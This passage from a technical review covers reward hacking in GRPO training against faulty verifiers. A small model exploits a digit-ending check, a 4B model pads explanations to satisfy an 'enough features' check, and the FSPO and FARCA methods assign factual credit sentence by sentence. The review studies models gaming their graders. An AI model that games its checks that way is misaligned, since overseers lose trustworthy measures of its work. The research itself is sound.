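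One experiment tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

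The small loss from auditing only a quarter is encouraging, but this task has one obvious shortcut, and the auditor was always right. Auditors of factual writing would be much less reliable, as the specialists in the *DeepFact* test were. Occasional correct grading is not always enough, either. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, using the perfect verifier in one step out of ten mostly rescued the runs that had levelled off, but the "python" run still collapsed unless the verifier was used in every second step.

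### Training against seven faulty verifiers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares several realistic grader faults on a task where the true reward can be computed exactly. In this task, a rule-based system allows or blocks requests from software agents according to ten features, such as the user's role and the target of the request. The model has to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every minimal set of features that settles the decision. The true reward combines precision and recall over the cited features, with deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision.

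A 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.731 before this training. The table shows its true score after 150 steps with each verifier. It gives two scores where Arunkumar and colleagues ran the training twice.

| Fault in the verifier | True score after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses an outdated set of rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 |
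| Cannot tell similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Rewards recall but not precision | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 |

Heavy random noise and the check for "enough" features did the most damage. The noise was extreme because misreading each of ten features 15% of the time corrupts about 80% of explanations. The check for "enough" features failed because citing extra features never lowers the score, so the model learned to cite about eight features when three had determined the decision. In one run, the verifier's score on new cases was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. Rewarding recall alone also led the model to cite unneeded features.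 The model learned almost nothing from the check on the decision alone, because every answer in the group earned the same reward in 137 of the 150 steps.

The outdated rules made the verifier's scores far lower than the true ones but did little harm, because the verifier still ranked most explanations correctly and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured how often each verifier gave the worse of two explanations the higher score. At the same rate of ranking errors, verifiers whose scores were too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those whose scores were too low.

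They then repeated the work with other software, models and settings. The check for "enough" features lowered the true score in all ten runs, and by more than twice the standard error in seven of them. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and they could not explain the difference. Overly generous verifiers again did more damage than overly strict ones, though the estimate of how much more was very uncertain. However, they cite an experiment on school mathematics in which random false rejections did more harm than random false acceptances, so a strict verifier is not always safer.

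The experiments can't establish a safe error rate for a verifier such as VeriScore, because explaining an access decision, adding decimals and writing code are very different from free-form factual writing. They support checking, before training starts, how a verifier ranks answers to the same question, including padded ones. A verifier that underrates every answer equally should do little harm, but one that underrates obscure facts more than others, as VeriScore may, would teach the model to leave them out.

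### Assigning credit within an answer

Even with a perfect verifier, training can discourage true claims, because GRPO normally applies the same advantage to every word of an answer. If answer B, the detailed penicillin answer with errors, scores below its group's average, training makes its sixteen true claims less likely along with its four false ones. Over many samples, the true claims should also appear in better answers and become more likely again, but this takes time, and a rare fact may not appear often enough.

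Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, adjust the advantage sentence by sentence in a method called FSPO. They apply it to the reasoning that a model writes before a short answer. The training questions come with Wikipedia passages, and a small verifier called HHEM-2.1 labels each sentence as supported, contradicted or neither. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer plus the average of the sentence labels, which count as 1, −1 and 0. If $A$ is the resulting advantage of the whole output, each word gets

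$$\hat{A} = \begin{cases} |A| & \text{if its sentence is supported} \\ -|A| & \text{if its sentence is contradicted} \\ A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

FSPO adjusts training for individual sentences, making true sentences in bad outputs more likely and false sentences in good outputs less likely. Li and Ng used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Accuracy on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell a correct answer from a hallucinated one, rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. FSPO also beat a version with the same reward but no sentence-level adjustment. That result is better evidence for the adjustment than the comparison with the untrained model.

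A sentence can still contain both a true and a false claim, and the verifier may be wrong about either. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, address both problems. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into claims and marks the words that express each one. HHEM then gives the claim a score, which the method converts to a number $r$ between −1 for unsupported and 1 for supported. To estimate whether that score is reliable, the method deletes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If the score changes a lot, the verdict probably rested on real evidence. If it barely changes, the verifier may have been guessing from the wording. With $\Delta$ as the size of the change, the reliability weight and the new advantage are

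$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta-0.16)/0.2}}, \qquad \bar{A} = (1-w)A + w\,r\,|A|$$

Suppose an output has an advantage of −1 and contains a claim with $r = 0.9$. If deleting the evidence changes the score by 0.8, the weight is 0.96 and the claim's words get an advantage of +0.83. If the score does not change, the weight is 0.31 and the words get −0.41, because their advantage then depends mostly on that of the whole output.

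Xie and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models and compared FARCA with several other methods, including FaithRL, which also scores individual reasoning steps. The figures are averages over four hallucination tests, and higher is better.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| GRPO, final answers only | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| FSPO | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| FaithRL | 23.6 | 18.4 |
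| FARCA | 25.4 | 20.6 |

Ordinary GRPO on the same questions also accounted for most of FARCA's improvement over the untrained models. On Qwen, removing either the reliability weights or the matching of claims to words lowered the average by about one point. These differences are small, and Xie and colleagues report no repeated runs. FARCA beat GRPO by ten points on a mathematics test, although both methods used ordinary GRPO for the mathematics problems. Factual credit on a separate set of questions seems unlikely to explain such a large gain, so the runs may have differed in some other way. FSPO did poorly here, which conflicts with Li and Ng's result, but in this comparison it was a baseline on smaller models.

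The reliability weight can also be too low for invented details, because they often have no relevant evidence to delete. If the verifier gives such a detail an $r$ of −0.9 both before and after the deletion, the weight is only 0.31. In an output with an advantage of +1, the invented words then get +0.41, so training still makes them more likely.

Neither method has been shown to work for free-form answers, since both rely on questions with a known final answer and supplied evidence. Applied directly to long answers, they could also encourage padding. Under FORK's reward, for example, the padded penicillin answer, D, scores below its group's average, so ordinary GRPO would make it less likely. But every sentence in D is true. Li and Ng's rule would make the negative advantage positive for each supported sentence, including the filler, and FARCA would do the same for any claim with a high enough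 reliability weight. Sentence-level credit for free-form writing would therefore have to account for whether a sentence is useful as well as true.
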